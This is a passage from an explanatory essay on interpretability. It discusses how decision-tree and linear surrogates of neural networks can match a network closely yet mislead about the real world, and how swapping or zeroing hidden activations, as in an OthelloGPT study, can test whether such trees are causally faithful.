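People who use a surrogate to learn about the world can reach different conclusions depending on which black box it imitates. Lu and Lee also used the Boston data to grow two trees, one imitating a random forest and the other a support vector machine. The number of rooms and the neighbourhood's social status were important in both trees. The third important attribute was air pollution in the forest's tree and crime in the other. Lu and Lee call both interpretations valid, and suggest that an estate agent could choose the first for a client interested in the environment and the second for a client worried about safety.

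High fidelity doesn't show which black box is closer to the truth. Each tree may well be faithful to its own black box, but a client's interests are not evidence of what drives house prices.

Eshbaugh studies this gap with a linearity score, the R² of the best linear surrogate against the network. A score near 1 means that a linear formula reproduces most of the network's behaviour, but the score does not measure whether that behaviour is correct.

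On artificial data generated from *x* sin *x* with some noise, the network predicted the outcome very well (R² of 0.98), but its linearity score was −0.01. The linear surrogate was useless, and its low fidelity made that clear. On the medical insurance data, the linear surrogate had a fidelity of 0.92 but predicted actual costs worse than a linear model fitted to them directly. Its high fidelity did not reveal that it had lost the advantage that made the network worth using.

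Some loss was unavoidable, because no linear surrogate can predict the costs better than the best linear fit. The size of the loss is harder to explain. If both linear models were the best possible fits on the same data, the surrogate could do worse than the direct fit only by copying a linear trend in the network's errors. Its R² was 0.11 lower, but the network left only 0.13 of the variance in the costs unexplained. A linear correction should then have raised the network's R² from 0.87 to about 0.98, which seems unlikely. Part of the loss may therefore come from how the models were fitted or tested.

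The California house-price data are a more convincing example. Fidelity was about the same in the middle of the income range as in the top tenth, but the surrogate's typical error was 0.199 higher than the network's in the middle and 0.086 lower at the top. These surrogates were linear, however, and trees can behave differently. TREPAN's trees, for example, predicted the true labels better than trees grown directly on those labels.

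None of this is a problem for a surrogate used only to audit a network. An auditor wants to know what the network does, including its mistakes, so a surrogate that corrected them would be less useful. Eshbaugh accepts that high-fidelity explanations are informative about a model's behaviour.

Oh distinguishes understanding a model from understanding the phenomenon it predicts, and argues that the first can lead to the second if researchers test what they find. In one study that Oh describes, explanations of a network trained on pancreas images led researchers to hypothesize that clusters of hormone-producing cells lie closer to fat cells in people with type 2 diabetes. They then tested this hypothesis by measuring those distances and analyzing the difference statistically.

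### Do trees built on activations do better?

TreeView and similar methods seem better able to avoid the problem of different reasons, because they divide the network's own activations. If the bank's network responds to birthplace but not to district, its hidden units should respond to birthplace too. But the explanation can still substitute district for birthplace at a later step, when TreeView describes each cluster in terms of input attributes. If birthplace and district always match, a random forest can predict the cluster equally well from either one, and the analyst may conclude that the cluster represents the district.

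A cluster can also predict the output without causing it. Suppose two hidden units both have an activation of 2 for applicants the network approves and 0 for those it refuses. The output layer multiplies the first by 1 and the second by 0, so the second has no effect. A tree that tests only the second unit would still have perfect fidelity. TreeView would probably put both units in the same factor, because it groups units by their activation patterns and not by how the network uses them.

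An intervention could tell these cases apart. In the earlier toy network, example 5 has low activations in both factors, and the tree assigns it to class C. An analyst could replace its factor 1 activations with the high ones from example 1, leave factor 2 unchanged, and run the rest of the network. The tree predicts that the output will change to A. If the output stays at C, factor 1 doesn't control it in the way the tree implies.

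Repeating this for many pairs of inputs would give a measure of fidelity under intervention:

$$\Pr\big[\,g(h_{i \leftarrow z}(x)) = T(c_{i \leftarrow z}(x))\,\big]$$

Here *h*<sub>*i*←*z*</sub>(*x*) is the list of activations for input *x*, with those in factor *i* taken from another input *z*, and *c*<sub>*i*←*z*</sub>(*x*) is the resulting list of cluster labels. As before, *g* is the rest of the network and *T* is the tree. The analyst should also swap activations between inputs in the same cluster. The tree predicts that this won't change the output, so if the output changes, the cluster combines activations that the network treats differently. As with invented applicants, some swaps will create combinations that never occur naturally, and the network's response to those may mean little.

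In the closest published experiment, *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) studied a transformer trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. For each of many hidden units, they grew a tree of depth four to predict the unit's activation from the state of the board. In one layer, these trees had an R² above 0.7 for 913 of 2,048 units.

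They then replaced such units with the outputs of their trees. The network still predicted legal moves accurately, but its accuracy fell sharply when they instead deleted the units or fixed them at their average values. This is good evidence that the trees captured the part of the units' activity that the network needs.

A second experiment tested specific rules. A move in Othello is legal if it traps a line of the opponent's pieces, so a move to the same square can be legal because of a diagonal in one position and a row in another. For each of the 60 playable squares, Singh and colleagues used the trees to find units that respond to one such pattern, then set those units to zero. They compared positions where that pattern made the move legal with positions where a different pattern did.

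| | Targeted pattern | Other pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Average fall in the move's probability, all 60 squares | 0.057 | 0.031 |
| Probability fell below 1% of its original value, all 60 squares | 5.8% | 1.5% |
| Probability fell below 1% of its original value, 48 outer squares | 7.7% | 0.8% |
| Probability fell below 10% of its original value, 48 outer squares | 34.4% | 7.9% |

The effect was clearly stronger for the targeted pattern, so the trees had identified something causal. But the tenfold difference in the third row comes from an analysis that left out the 12 squares near the centre after they gave poor results. Even on the outer squares, the move kept at least a tenth of its original probability in about two-thirds of positions. Singh and colleagues conclude that the network must have other mechanisms that the trees miss.

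These trees lead from inputs to activations, like TreeView's forests, so experiments with them don't test a tree that leads from clusters of activations to an output. Zhang and colleagues deleted filters and compared the effect with their tree's estimates, but their tree groups images by weights, not activations. Shafran and colleagues moved activations between regions, but didn't use a tree. The TreeView, YASENN and cluster-path papers report no interventions on activations, and the coloured-patch experiment changed the images. For a network as small as the one in the TreeView demonstration, testing a tree of activation clusters by changing the activations would need little more than the stored activations and the layers that follow them.
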